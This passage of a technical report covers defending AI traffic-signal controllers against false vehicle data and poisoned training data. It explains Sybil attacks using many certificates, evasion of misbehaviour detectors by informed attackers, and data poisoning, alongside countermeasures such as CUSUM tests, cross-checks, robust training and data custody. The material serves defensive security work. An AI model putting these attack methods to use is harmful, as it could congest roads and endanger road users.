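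The two schemes also remove misbehaving cars differently. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) distinguishes active revocation, in which the authorities publish a list of revoked certificates, from passive revocation, in which they refuse to issue new ones. The American system uses both. European practice relies on passive revocation for cars' short-lived certificates, and the software supplier Keyfactor notes in its *C-ITS ECA Overview* that the European rules disable certificate fields that would point a receiver to the right list.

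Passive revocation avoids the distribution problem but takes full effect only when the car's existing certificates run out. That could take a week or three years, depending on the car's supply. Frequent renewal therefore improves security, but a car without a connection will eventually be unable to send trusted messages.

### How trains authenticate messages

The European Train Control System (ETCS) authenticates radio messages in another way. In its radio-based form, a trackside computer called a radio block centre tells each train how far it may proceed, and the train reports its position. When they connect, both sides use a shared secret key and fresh random numbers to create a key for that session. The sender uses the session key to calculate a short code from each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results.

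A message authentication code is much faster to compute than a digital signature, but anyone who can check it can also forge it, because checking and forging use the same key. That is acceptable between a train and a radio block centre, since each trusts the other and has already identified it. It would not work for cars that broadcast their messages, because every receiver would need the key and could then impersonate the sender.

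Authentication with shared keys requires many secrets. If each pair of a train and a radio block centre had its own key, 500 trains and 20 centres would need 10,000 keys, whereas a signature scheme would need only 520 public-private key pairs. ETCS also uses an authentication code of only 64 bits based on Triple DES, an old cipher that the US standards institute NIST no longer approves for protecting new data.

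ETCS authenticates radio messages, so a movement authority is harder to fake with a cheap transmitter than the Polish radio-stop signal. But this protects only the radio connection. The beacons between the rails that give a train its position carry an error-detecting code but no authentication. A machine-learning traffic manager would probably receive train positions from a control-centre database, where the message authentication codes no longer protect them.

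### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular private key sent exactly this message, but it gives no evidence that the content is true. If a car's on-board unit reports a stationary car 250 metres from the stop line, the roadside unit can verify the whole credential chain, but these checks do not establish whether a car is there. The false reports in the I-SIG study would pass all of them.

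Secure hardware only narrows this gap. Brecht and colleagues assume that each unit keeps its private keys in a protected chip, which makes them hard to copy to another device. But the chip signs whatever the rest of the unit gives it, so an owner who alters the software or feeds the unit a false satellite position can obtain genuine signatures on untrue reports without access to the key.

The designers knew about this problem and planned to detect misbehaving devices from their messages. But their risk assessment covered only systems that warn drivers and explicitly left out vehicle control and traffic management. They found that the main danger of false messages was that annoyed drivers would switch the equipment off. They also concluded that an attacker who broke into the credential system would pose no direct risk to life, because they assumed a driver would see the warning and decide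 what to do.

That assumption doesn't hold for an AI controller at a junction, because the controller acts on the reports with no driver in between. A road agency that connects such a controller to vehicle messages therefore can't simply adopt the original assessment. The conflict monitor in the signal cabinet still prevents the worst outcomes, but the agency has to assess the risk of delay and congestion itself.

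### One car posing as many

A car with 20 certificates valid in the same week could mount a Sybil attack by using them all at once and claiming a different position with each. The certificates are pseudonymous, so the roadside unit could not tell that they belong to one car.

Sources differ on the figure of 20. Brecht and colleagues recommend *at least* 20 and assume an average of 40 in one calculation, while a University of Virginia guide (2022) gives the usual American number as *up to* 20 a week. For Europe, researchers often cite a limit of 100, but an agency should take the number from the current European certificate policy.

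If the roadside software counts each valid certificate as one vehicle, as assumed in the table, these numbers are high enough for most of the false-data attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Invented vehicles present at once | Compromised units needed, 20 certificates each | Units needed, 100 certificates each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late arrival reported to I-SIG | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A colluding driver in the Monaco simulation | 10 | 1 | 1 |
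| Cologne junction, 10 in each of two lanes | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Cologne junction, 20 in each of two lanes | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Two lanes filled to the edge of radio range | 90 | 5 | 1 |

A single American unit could therefore supply all 20 false vehicles for the weaker attack that Saleh and colleagues simulated. It would have no certificate left for its own genuine reports, but an attacker parked beside the road would not need one. With 40 certificates, the same unit could also carry out the stronger attack.

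Stealing the unit's whole three-year supply of certificates would not increase the number of false vehicles, because receivers reject certificates for any week but the current one. An attacker could increase the number by hiring or compromising more cars. The last row is only a geometrical limit, which none of these studies tested.

The designers accepted this risk to save storage. In an earlier trial, each certificate was valid for its own five-minute period, so a car could never have two valid ones at once. But three years' supply came to more than 300,000 certificates, and over 95% of them would have expired unused because people drive for less than an hour a day on average. A single certificate for the whole week would also have prevented Sybil attacks, but then anyone with a few receivers could have tracked the car all week.

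A protected chip could reduce the risk without requiring more certificates by refusing to sign with more than one certificate in any five-minute period. Limiting the number of signatures per second would also help, because twenty false vehicles that each broadcast ten times a second need 200 signatures a second, while a real car needs 10. Either rule would have to run inside the chip, since an attacker who controls the rest of the unit could remove a rule that ran there.

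Once the authorities have identified the car, a single entry on the revocation list covers all its certificates, so all its false vehicles disappear together. The attacker would then need another enrolled unit to continue. Certificates therefore help even against Sybil attacks, because without them an attacker could keep creating new identities.

### Where encryption does its work

Encryption matters more behind the roadside unit, where specific machines exchange data that outsiders don't need to read. Under CISA's joint guidance, access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems in operational technology, alongside any AI-specific measures.

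On a network like the one in Michigan, a modern encryption protocol such as TLS, which secures websites, would have hidden the data sent between junctions and the control centre. TLS can also make both ends prove their identity with certificates, and it detects altered or replayed messages.

Agencies should confirm they have this second kind of protection, because encryption alone does not always provide it. Some encryption methods combine each bit of the message with a bit from a secret stream. If an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted message, the same bit flips in the decrypted message. An attacker who doesn't know the key could therefore change a queue of 5 vehicles, stored as 00000101, to 21, stored as 00010101. Authenticated encryption adds a code that lets the receiver detect the change.

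Remote maintenance needs at least as much protection, because a technician may be able to change timings, software and keys remotely. Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from collecting the password or watching the session. But someone who steals the technician's laptop while it is logged in can use the encrypted connection, and the encryption may hide their actions from the agency's network monitor.

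Stored training data raise a confidentiality concern that live queue lengths do not. CISA and its partners warn that collecting operational data in one place helps an attacker plan a more targeted attack. Months of logs show when each junction comes closest to overflowing, and in some systems they also show where individual cars went. Encrypting the disks and backups protects against theft but not against poisoning by someone with access to the logging account, because the system will encrypt their false records along with the rest and decrypt them for the next training run.

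Encrypting model weights gives limited protection. With the layer sizes that Saleh and colleagues report, the Cologne policy has 5,768 weights, which fit into about 23 kilobytes. Anyone with access to the file could copy it almost instantly, so a supplier has good commercial reasons to encrypt it. But encryption does little against false reports from the roadside, as the Cologne results showed, or against an intruder who can rewrite every input, since that intruder is probably already inside the control centre, possibly on the machine that decrypts the weights. Preventing someone from replacing the file is a separate task that requires a signature.

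### Compromised endpoints

Encryption protects data between two endpoints, but the data have to be readable at each endpoint. An attacker who controls a roadside unit can therefore read everything that cars send to it, even if it was encrypted on the way, and can alter the reports before sending them to the control centre over a secure connection.

Vehicle signatures do not solve this, because they cover only the individual messages and not the summary that software makes from them. Suppose twelve cars send signed reports and the roadside unit reduces them to a count of 12. No car signed that count, so if the unit forwards 22 instead, the policy has no signature that would reveal the change. The unit can sign its own summary, but that only proves which unit sent it.

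An agency could move this point by forwarding the original signed messages to the software that counts them, or by storing a sample of the messages so that an auditor can recount later. Both options use more bandwidth and storage, and keeping messages from identifiable trips creates a privacy problem. The agency would also still have to trust the counting software, because something has to turn the messages into the sixteen numbers.

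### Logins, device identity and old equipment

People and machines need credentials too. If every engineer has a personal account, the log shows whose account changed a timing plan, and the agency can close the account when the engineer leaves. Requiring a second factor, such as a hardware key, prevents someone from logging in with only a guessed or stolen password, which would help against automated guessing like that in Monterrey. These measures don't stop insiders from misusing their own accounts, but narrow permissions can limit what they reach. For example, an engineer who retimes junctions seldom needs permission to edit training data.

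Machines can identify themselves with certificates in much the same way. The control centre should be able to confirm that it is connected to the controller at a particular junction, and the controller should accept commands only from the control centre. A shared factory password is not enough, because it cannot distinguish between the devices that use it. Each device needs its own private key, ideally in protected hardware, and someone has to record which key belongs in which cabinet.

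Many older devices have nowhere to store a cryptographic key and too little computing power to use one. If the device is wired, an agency can install a small gateway in the cabinet to handle encryption and authentication for it. This protects the long link to the control centre, but the short cable between the gateway and the device remains exposed to anyone with a key to the cabinet. Gateways don't help with detectors that transmit by radio from under the asphalt, like those IOActive examined, so the agency has to choose between replacing them and treating their data as untrusted.

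### Keys that have to last for decades

Cars and signal cabinets stay in service much longer than most computers, and every certificate expires. If an agency forgets to renew one, the effect can be the same as an attack on availability, because a correctly working controller will not connect to the control centre. A wrong clock can also block the connection by making a valid certificate look expired. The renewal process therefore needs testing as much as the cryptography does, and so does the procedure for recovering a junction that has already lost its connection.

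Root authorities also need replacing. In the American design, a group of electors can introduce a new root by signing a ballot, and devices accept the root if enough electors agree. Cars can therefore adopt a new root without visiting a garage, even after an attacker has compromised the old one.

A large enough quantum computer would be more disruptive because it could recover private keys from the public keys used in today's vehicle signatures. Brecht and colleagues planned for a change of algorithm, but their method of deriving many keys from one relies on the same mathematics and would need a new design. The codes that protect ETCS messages would be much less vulnerable because they use shared secrets and have no public key to attack.

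The replacement signatures are much larger. ECDSA P-256, a common choice today, produces signatures of 64 bytes. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the main post-quantum signature standard from NIST, needs 2,420 bytes, about 38 times as many. For 100 cars that each broadcast ten times a second, the signatures alone would take up

$$100 \times 10 \times 2{,}420 \times 8 \approx 19.4 \text{ million bits per second}$$

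compared with about 0.5 million today. A typical channel for Wi-Fi-based vehicle radio carries about 6 million. One signature would not even fit into an ordinary Wi-Fi frame, which holds at most 2,304 bytes of data. The certificates would grow too, because ML-DSA-44 public keys take up 1,312 bytes.

Falcon-512, a smaller post-quantum signature that NIST has also selected, needs about 666 bytes but is harder to implement safely. That is still about ten times the present size and would crowd the channel, so cars might have to broadcast less often or attach their certificates to fewer messages. Wired links have enough capacity to avoid most of this problem.

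A vehicle's broadcast only has to resist forgery for a few seconds, so recording it today would not help an attacker who later has a quantum computer. But someone can record an encrypted maintenance session now and decrypt it with a quantum computer years later, and it may contain network plans or passwords that are still in use. This is a reason to upgrade the encryption of links first. The root keys built into long-lived equipment should follow soon after.

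Vehicles will take the longest to switch to new signatures. As long as roadside units accept the old signatures, an attacker with a quantum computer could pose as an old car, however well the new cars are protected. An agency would eventually have to stop trusting old cars that are still on the road, or limit how much reports from those cars can influence the traffic lights.

### How much of this is in use

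Wille, Skytterholm and Meland (2025), in *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, interviewed 12 experts, mostly from road authorities, and found that operational use of these certificate systems on European roads was still limited. They expect authorities to outsource much of the work, partly because transport has few PKI specialists. Denmark was planning a small demonstration but had not decided whether to deploy, and counted the PKI among its greatest obstacles.

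Austria had gone furthest, and its experience shows that a valid signature may still be useless if the receiving car doesn't trust its issuer. When the Austrian motorway operator chose a system in 2019, it could have joined the root authority that the European Commission finances. But Volkswagen was then the only manufacturer with suitable radios in cars on the road, and those cars trusted Volkswagen's own PKI, so they would have ignored secure messages signed under the European root. The operator therefore signs its warnings through Volkswagen. In the interview, which seems to date from 2024, the Austrian expert hoped that everyone would soon move to the common European system together. In July 2026, the European Commission still described the website where it publishes that system's trust lists as a pilot.

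Certificate rules are less standardised in North America. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report from an association of car and telecoms companies, says that the United States and Canada have no commonly accepted certificate policy. Two devices with certificates from different providers may therefore reject each other's genuine messages. The association has an interest in wider deployment and offers its own draft policy, but European experience supports its basic point.

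Rejecting messages from unrecognised providers gives a junction controller bad data even when there is no attack. If three cars in ten use a provider that the roadside unit does not recognise, the controller counts a queue of 20 equipped cars as 14. A policy trained on complete counts would then give too little green time to roads where those cars are common. An agency that rejects unrecognised messages needs another way to count the vehicles that sent them, such as cameras or road loops.

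Vehicle certificates also do not directly affect most learned controllers now in use on roads. The Nashville system relies on the state's radar units, so its protection depends on how well the state secures those units, their network and the logins at the traffic management centre.

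## How can false data with a valid signature be detected?

A valid signature does not show that a report is true, so the receiver has to judge the content separately. Misbehaviour detection means finding false messages sent by holders of valid credentials. The simplest checks compare a message with physical limits or the sender's earlier messages. Checks against cameras, road detectors or other junctions take more resources but are harder for a false report to pass.

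### Checks on the messages alone

A check on physical limits takes only a few comparisons per message. A roadside unit can reject messages in which a car reports a speed of 300 km/h, a position off the road, or the same position as another car. It can also limit how fast the reported queue grows. With a limit of one new vehicle per lane every two seconds, the attacker in the Cologne simulation would have needed at least 40 seconds to add twenty imaginary vehicles to a lane, but could then have kept them there for hours.

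The next check compares a car's successive messages. At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 metres in the tenth of a second between two messages, so a jump of 70 metres must be either an error or a falsified position. *A Location Validation Technique to Mitigate GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2024) applies this check to a fleet of electric vehicles. A server finds the road for each reported position, checks that successive roads connect, and calculates the distance between the positions along them. If either result is implausible, the server prompts the car to authenticate its next few messages.

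False data passes both checks if it is consistent. A parked car could report that it is approaching the junction, slowing down and joining a queue, with each message agreeing with the one before. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* why more sophisticated anomaly detectors have the same weakness. Such a detector learns which movements are possible, so it accepts any possible movement, including one the vehicle is not making.

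### Checks against other sensors and other junctions

A camera can show whether a car is at the position it reports. A wire loop at the stop line gives a cruder check by counting vehicles. If signed reports show 12 cars leaving on one green and the loop counts 5 vehicles, at least some of the 12 were probably fake. A loop count higher than the number of reported cars is not evidence of false data, because many real vehicles have no radio. These comparisons fail if the attacker controls both sources. For example, an intruder in the control centre might be able to alter the loop counts along with the reports.

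Junctions can also check each other's data. In *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026), a roadside unit examines the path a car claims to have taken since the previous unit. The car should keep getting farther from the previous unit and closer to the current one. A fake car that first appears halfway along the street has no earlier record, but neither does a real car that has just left a driveway. The check also tracks cars between junctions, which removes some of the privacy that changing certificates gives drivers. Comparing total counts between junctions avoids this tracking, although side streets and car parks make it less exact.

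### A cumulative-sum test, step by step

A small error that persists is more likely to have a cause than a single suspicious measurement, which may be noise. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test detects persistent errors by adding them up. *Change Point Models for Real-time Cyber Attack Detection in Connected Vehicle Environment* (Comert, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) applied it to message rates and position jumps. The example below applies it to queues, using invented numbers.

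Suppose loops at both ends of a lane count vehicles in and out, which gives a predicted queue every ten seconds. Let $x_t$ be the queue in the signed reports minus the predicted queue. The test keeps a running sum:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - K), \qquad C_0 = 0, \qquad \text{alarm if } C_t > H$$

The allowance $K$ is subtracted each time so that ordinary errors do not build up, and $H$ is the alarm threshold. Comert and colleagues set $K$ to half the standard deviation of the errors and $H$ to five times the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 vehicles, $K$ is 1 and $H$ is 10. In this example, an attacker starts inventing four vehicles in the fifth interval.

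| Interval | Invented vehicles | Gap $x_t$ | Sum $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 11: alarm |

The alarm comes in the third interval of the attack. A rule that flagged only single gaps of more than 6 vehicles, three times the spread, would have raised no alarm in any of the three intervals.

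The test also limits an attacker who knows its settings. To avoid an alarm over $n$ intervals, the attacker must keep the sum of the gaps to at most $H + nK$. Over an hour of 360 intervals, that is 370, whereas keeping twenty imaginary vehicles in the lane would require 7,200. The attacker can still exaggerate by about one vehicle in each interval, with an occasional larger burst, but this is about 5% of the original attack. The limit holds only if the loop data have not been falsified.

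If the errors are independent and normally distributed, these settings give one false alarm in about 930 observations, or one every two and a half hours for one lane. A junction with eight lanes would have one about every 20 minutes. Raising $H$ to 16 would reduce the junction's false alarms to one every six or seven hours, but detecting four invented vehicles would take about 20 seconds longer. Real errors would probably cause more false alarms, because a vehicle that one loop misses stays in the running count until something resets it.

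Comert and colleagues tested their version on 200-second simulations of a road in Clemson, South Carolina. In the false-information attack, a car broadcast random positions. The standard test produced 11.8% false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of at least 98%. It often flagged cars sending correct data just after a false message, because it added all the cars' data together. An adaptive version made no errors after careful tuning. But the attack was crude. Some of the false positions were about 70 metres and a tenth of a second apart, which implies a speed of 2,500 km/h, so a simple check for impossible speeds would have caught them.

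### Finding a false car from the roadside

In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues built a detector for the I-SIG junction system and tested it on the two attacks that Chen and colleagues had devised. The main difficulty was that a traffic camera covers only about 91 metres, while cars can report from 300 metres away, and the most damaging false reports come from the far end of that range.

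The detector starts with the vehicles the camera can see and works outwards. Beyond the camera's range, it uses a car-following model, which predicts the space a driver normally leaves to the car ahead:

$$\text{spacing} = v\tau + d$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ is a reaction time of 1.0 to 1.7 seconds, and $d$ is a stopping distance of 6.0 to 9.6 metres. At 10 metres per second, with $\tau$ at 1.5 seconds and $d$ at 8 metres, the next car should be about 23 metres behind. The farther a reported position is from the predicted one, the more suspicious the car.

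To account for vehicles without radios, the detector waits until they come into the camera's view and then estimates where they were earlier. When it runs live, it waits six seconds for them to appear.

The false car was the most suspicious vehicle in about 90% of attacked snapshots (the sets of vehicle reports from which I-SIG makes each plan) and always among the top five. Honest drivers who change lanes also depart from the model, so position alone was not enough to identify the attacker. The detector therefore removes each of the five suspects in turn and recalculates the signal plan. If removing one car cuts the total expected delay by more than a set percentage, the detector labels that car an attacker.

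Shen and colleagues simulated one real junction in the traffic simulator Vissim. When every car had a radio, the detector caught every attack without a false alarm. With radios in 25 to 75% of cars, it caught 95 to 100% of attacked snapshots at a false-alarm rate of 7%. Tightening the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms reduced detection to between 70 and 79%. Camera errors three times larger than normal made little difference, because a false car usually had to be more than 18 metres from its expected position to cause much delay.

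Many of the errors involved a car that had stopped in an empty lane while waiting to merge into the queue beside it. Its accurate report distorted I-SIG's queue estimate, and therefore the signal plan, just as a false report would, so the detector wrongly classified it as false. Ignoring the car for one signal plan would be reasonable, but revoking its certificates would not.

The calculations took about 15 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. With the six-second wait, the total is about 21 seconds, just within I-SIG's shortest planning interval of 22 seconds. An alarm a few seconds late does little harm, since the congestion attacks took about 18 minutes to reach full effect.

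### What a small false-alarm rate means at a busy junction

Suppose 300 vehicles are in range and each sends 10 messages a second. Together they send 10.8 million messages an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.01% of honest messages would produce 1,080 false alarms an hour.

Suppose one car sends false messages for a full hour. A detector that catches 99% of its 36,000 false messages raises 35,640 correct alarms, and 97% of all alarms during that hour are correct. But if such an attack happens in only one hour out of a thousand, the other hours add more than a million false alarms, and only about 3% of all alarms are correct. Because of this base-rate problem, even an accurate detector's alarms are mostly false when attacks are rare.

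Grouping alarms by car can greatly reduce false alarms. If errors were independent, any given pair of consecutive messages from an honest car would have a one in 100 million chance of both raising an alarm. At this junction, that would happen about once every nine hours. But a car with a faulty satellite receiver can send hundreds of bad positions in a row. Grouping also becomes harder when cars change certificates, or when an attacker spreads false reports over twenty certificates.

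A detector that checks less often can be usable with a much higher false-alarm rate. Shen and colleagues' simulations imply 63 to 126 snapshots an hour, so a 7% false-alarm rate would mean four to nine false alarms an hour at one junction, and several hundred across a city with 100 junctions. At 1%, each junction would have about one an hour, and the detector would miss up to 30% of attacked snapshots. However, an attacker has to falsify many snapshots in a row to build up congestion. If each had an independent 30% chance of escaping detection, fewer than three attackers in a thousand would falsify five in a row without being detected.

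How the threshold is set can also determine the number of false alarms. In *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, Lebaku, Li and colleagues (2025) predicted the positions of ten simulated cars from their earlier positions. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the prediction error. If the errors come from normal driving, this threshold flags 5% of normal cases. One check a second across all ten cars would then produce 180 false alarms an hour.

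An agency should match its response to the strength of the evidence. Ignoring one doubtful message loses almost no information, because the same car sends another a tenth of a second later. Excluding a car for several minutes requires more evidence, and reporting it to the certificate authorities requires more still.

### An attacker who knows the detector

A detector's performance against past attacks is a poor guide to its performance against an attacker who has studied it. As the CUSUM example showed, an attacker who knows the detector's limits can stay just inside them, so designers need to know how much harm such an attacker could still do. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker will learn how a defence works, since detectors are sold as products and researchers publish their designs.

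The standard test data make it hard to study how to detect false data with a valid signature. According to *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), the public dataset VeReMi contains logs of simulated vehicle messages with five position-falsification attacks, and its successor VeReMi NextGen has 15 attacks. Researchers can easily compare detectors on these recordings, but the recorded attackers cannot adapt to a detector. Researchers can also measure how many messages a detector classifies correctly, but not how much delay the false messages it misses would cause.

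In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) used an extended version of VeReMi and simulated an attacker who could not see inside the detector but knew the averages and typical spreads of normal data. This attacker hid false values in places where radio messages often have gaps anyway.

The study compared a reinforcement learning (RL) detector, which examines a sequence of messages and its own earlier decisions, with XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method. The RL detector was usually better in ordinary tests. When a car shifted its position by a constant amount, for example, it classified 99% of complete messages correctly, compared with 78% for XGBoost. But the informed attacker evaded the RL detector in 58 to 78% of attempts and XGBoost in 0.3 to 35%. The RL detector's overall accuracy stayed between 88 and 93%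 during these attacks, so an agency that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the detector that was easier to fool. The comparison covers only attacks that use random false speeds, and the ranking might differ for other types.

Fang and colleagues designed their defence for an attacker who knows fully how it works. After an ordinary anomaly check, their system uses earlier data that it judged to be clean to predict what an honest sensor should measure next. It then rejects a false movement, even a possible one, if it departs from the predicted path. They describe the worst attack mathematically and calculate its effect directly, instead of trying many attacks that might not include it. In their experiments, the additional checks greatly reduced the worst-case error but made estimates slightly worse when there was no attack.

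The studies with reported detection figures compare as follows.

| Study | Tested on | Attacks detected | False alarms | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comert and colleagues, standard CUSUM | Simulated road, random positions | At least 98% accuracy reported | 11.8% | Nothing about the detector |
| Shen and colleagues | Simulated junction, two attacks on I-SIG | 95–100%, or 70–100% with a stricter threshold | 7%, or 1% with a stricter threshold | I-SIG, but not the detector |
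| Sedar and Kalalas, RL detector | Simulated messages, random speeds | 22–42% of evasion attempts | Not given separately | Averages and spreads of normal data |
| Sedar and Kalalas, XGBoost | Same | 65–99.7% of evasion attempts | Not given separately | Same |

Shen and colleagues' result is the most relevant to traffic signals, but it may not hold against an attacker who had read their paper. Such an attacker would try to place the false car where the car-following model predicts one. Given the 18-metre finding, that would probably reduce the damage, but they did not measure by how much.

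### Rebuilding the traffic state

After a detector raises an alarm, the controller still needs an observation for its next decision. Discarding the suspicious data leaves gaps, and a policy that treats a missing queue measurement as zero may give a busy road too little green time. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that sits between the sensors and the controller and estimates the true traffic state. The model relies on a separate detector to flag when the data cannot be trusted, since it does not detect attacks itself.

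MDRC uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network also used to generate images. During training, the model learns to predict random noise added to clean traffic data. At the junction, it removes the predicted noise from the corrupted observation in several steps, using recent traffic and signal phases as context. When a sensor is missing, it keeps the values it has and fills in the others. It trains on several cities first, so it needs only a little data from a new one.

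In simulations based on traffic in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, MDRC cut average travel time by 6.77% under false data and by 12.75% when sensors were missing, compared with RobustLight, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. However, RobustLight did better in one New York test with missing sensors.

A comparison with fixed signal timing is more useful to an agency deciding whether to keep the AI controller running. Li and colleagues report travel times for fifteen combinations of three controllers and five datasets. When one of the four directions had no sensor data, every controller with MDRC beat fixed timing. When two directions had no data, every controller without MDRC did worse than fixed timing, while controllers with MDRC did better in nine combinations and worse in six. In the worst of those six, the average trip took 912 seconds with MDRC and 369 with fixed timing.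 An agency would therefore need a rule for when to stop estimating and switch to its fallback mode.

Two further tests used real equipment. In the first, Li and colleagues took an hour of morning-peak measurements from twelve detector channels at a real junction and artificially switched off half of them. MDRC reconstructed the missing channels from the others, the four preceding states and the previous signal phase. The result was much closer to the real measurements than the half-empty data, but that is a weak baseline. Repeating the last known value, or using the average for that time of day, would have been a stronger one.

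The second was a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which the software ran with physical equipment: four roadside radars, a small industrial computer, a server and a commercial signal controller. Over 9.16 hours and 32,389 cycles, the system produced a decision 99.79% of the time and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. MDRC, which the researchers timed separately, needed about 28 milliseconds per decision and the rest of the system about 10, well within the one-second cycle. This supports the claim that such a system can run fast enough at a junction. The researchers do not report testing any attacks on this equipment, so the evidence that the system resists them comes from simulation.

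The simulated attackers also had limits. Some could query the traffic policy to find harmful errors, but they did not take MDRC into account. Their false data consisted of noise or missing values, whereas the Cologne attacker reported a steady, believable queue. A model that has learned what normal traffic looks like may well leave such a queue unchanged. MDRC also processed every attacked observation, which is equivalent to having a detector that never misses an attack.

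### Making the policy less sensitive

Controllers can also tolerate some false data without detecting it. Many conventional ones smooth their measurements with a Kalman filter, which moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new reading. If it moves a fifth of the way, one speed reading that is 10 metres per second too high raises the estimate by 2 metres per second, but five in a row raise it by 6.7.

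Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, prove that a filter of this kind protects a conventional cruise controller only up to a certain false speed. They add an intrusion detector that triggers emergency braking, and prove that it helps prevent collisions if it is accurate and fast enough. The base-rate problem is serious here too. A detector that checked ten times a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per check would cause an unnecessary emergency stop about every 17 minutes.

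Robust training exposes a learned policy to false inputs from the start. While the policy learns to maximise its reward, a simulated opponent changes its observations within a limit $\varepsilon$ to minimise that reward. The policy learns to avoid decisions that depend heavily on a single number. However, it may perform worse when the traffic data are genuine, and it has been trained only against particular opponents.

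A certificate of robustness offers more than practice. It is a mathematical proof that no input error within a stated budget can change a particular decision, whichever method the attacker uses. One simple kind compares the scores that the policy gives its two best phases. If the lead of the best phase is $m$, and an error in input $i$ can change that lead by at most $L_i$ times the size of the error, the decision is safe whenever

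$$m > \sum_i L_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Suppose the eastern phase leads the northern one by 0.6, and an attacker can falsify two northern queue lengths, each with $L_i = 2$. Adding five nonexistent vehicles per lane changes each input by 5/40, or 0.125. The lead can then shrink by at most 2 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.5, so the decision cannot change. With ten vehicles per lane, the lead could shrink by up to 1.0, so the decision might change.

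The certificate covers one decision at a time, so a close choice between two phases may have no useful guarantee. It also does not show that the chosen phase was good, because a policy that ignored every sensor would be perfectly robust in this sense, just like a fixed plan.

In traffic control, ten false vehicles produce exactly the same input as ten real ones, so a policy that is guaranteed not to react to the false queue will not react to the real one either. An image classifier seldom has this problem, because the small changes it should ignore do not turn one road sign into another.

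An independent sensor can ease the conflict between resisting false data and responding to real traffic, because it makes large falsifications detectable. In the CUSUM example, an attacker can sustain an error of only about one vehicle without triggering an alarm. A policy certified against errors of one or two vehicles would lose little of its ability to respond to real traffic.

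## How can poisoned training data be kept out or made harmless?

An agency can take longer to check training data than live reports, which must be checked before the controller's next decision. Weeks may pass between a detector recording a queue and a model training on that record. In that time, the agency can check where each record came from and whether other evidence supports it. If some poisoned records still get through, the training method can limit how much they change the policy.

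### Custody of the records

The main official advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's alert announcing the guide, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages owners of critical infrastructure to review it but does not require them to do anything.

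The guide starts with provenance, a record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. For a queue count, the record could include the detector, its software version, the program that converted the raw signal into a count, and any engineer who later corrected it. Suppose a technician discovers in June that somebody tampered with a detector in March. Engineers can use the provenance records to remove every count from that detector and identify every model trained on them. They might otherwise have to discard three months of data from the whole network.

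A hash of the dataset shows whether anyone has changed it, because altering a single count produces a different hash. But an intruder who can rewrite the data can often replace the stored hash too. The NSA therefore recommends signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the new version. Engineers may have good reason to revise a log, for example to remove a week when roadworks had cut a detector's cable, and the signature shows whose key approved the change.

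The guide also recommends an append-only log, to which people can add entries but not change old ones. A common way to build one is a hash chain:

$$h_t = H(x_t \,\|\, h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the data for day $t$, and $H$ calculates a hash from that data and the previous day's hash. If an intruder changes the data for day 3, the hashes for day 3 and every later day change. The intruder could recalculate them all, but the latest hash would not match a copy that an outside auditor had kept. The agency adds corrections as new entries. It may still need to delete old data, especially data that shows where individual cars went, so the log should record deletions too.

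Few people or programs need permission to write to the training database. The logging software needs to add records but not change them, and the training program only needs to read them. Before each training run, the program should verify the database's certificate. If that check fails, the NSA advises stopping the training and auditing the whole database.

Controllers like those in Cologne and Nashville learned in simulation, so custody has to cover the simulator's code, its traffic scenarios and the reward calculation. For outside suppliers, the guide suggests requiring a formal statement that their data and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier could sign that statement honestly and still provide poisoned data if it didn't know about the poisoning.

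### When the sensor recorded a falsehood

Custody protects a record only after it enters the store. In the earlier example of a demand estimator, an attacker tampered with a detector on 10 of 20 weekdays and hid 9 of the 27 vehicles that left in each cycle. The false counts would have correct hashes and valid signatures, and the append-only log would preserve them unchanged. Custody would not catch the attack that Li and colleagues tested in a maze either, because it alters rewards and observations on their way to the learner. The NSA similarly warns that provenance data attached to images and other media cannot show by itself that the content is "true".

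An agency therefore needs evidence from outside the suspected sensor. For data collected from the web, the guide suggests trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different sites. The equivalent at a junction is a second detector. If the next junction downstream counts 27 vehicles per cycle and the compromised detector counts 18, the difference is 324 vehicles an hour. That is hard to miss unless the attacker has tampered with both detectors or side streets could explain the gap. However, CISA and its partners warn that good sensor data can be difficult to collect in widely distributed OT. Where detectors often fail, engineers may blame the discrepancy on a fault.

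Attackers can also exploit the timing of data collection. Wikipedia publishes copies of its data twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made and get them into it before anyone corrects them. According to an industry analysis cited in the guide, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The guide recommends randomising the order in which pages are copied, or freezing edits long enough for review. With either measure, an attacker has to keep control of the data for longer.

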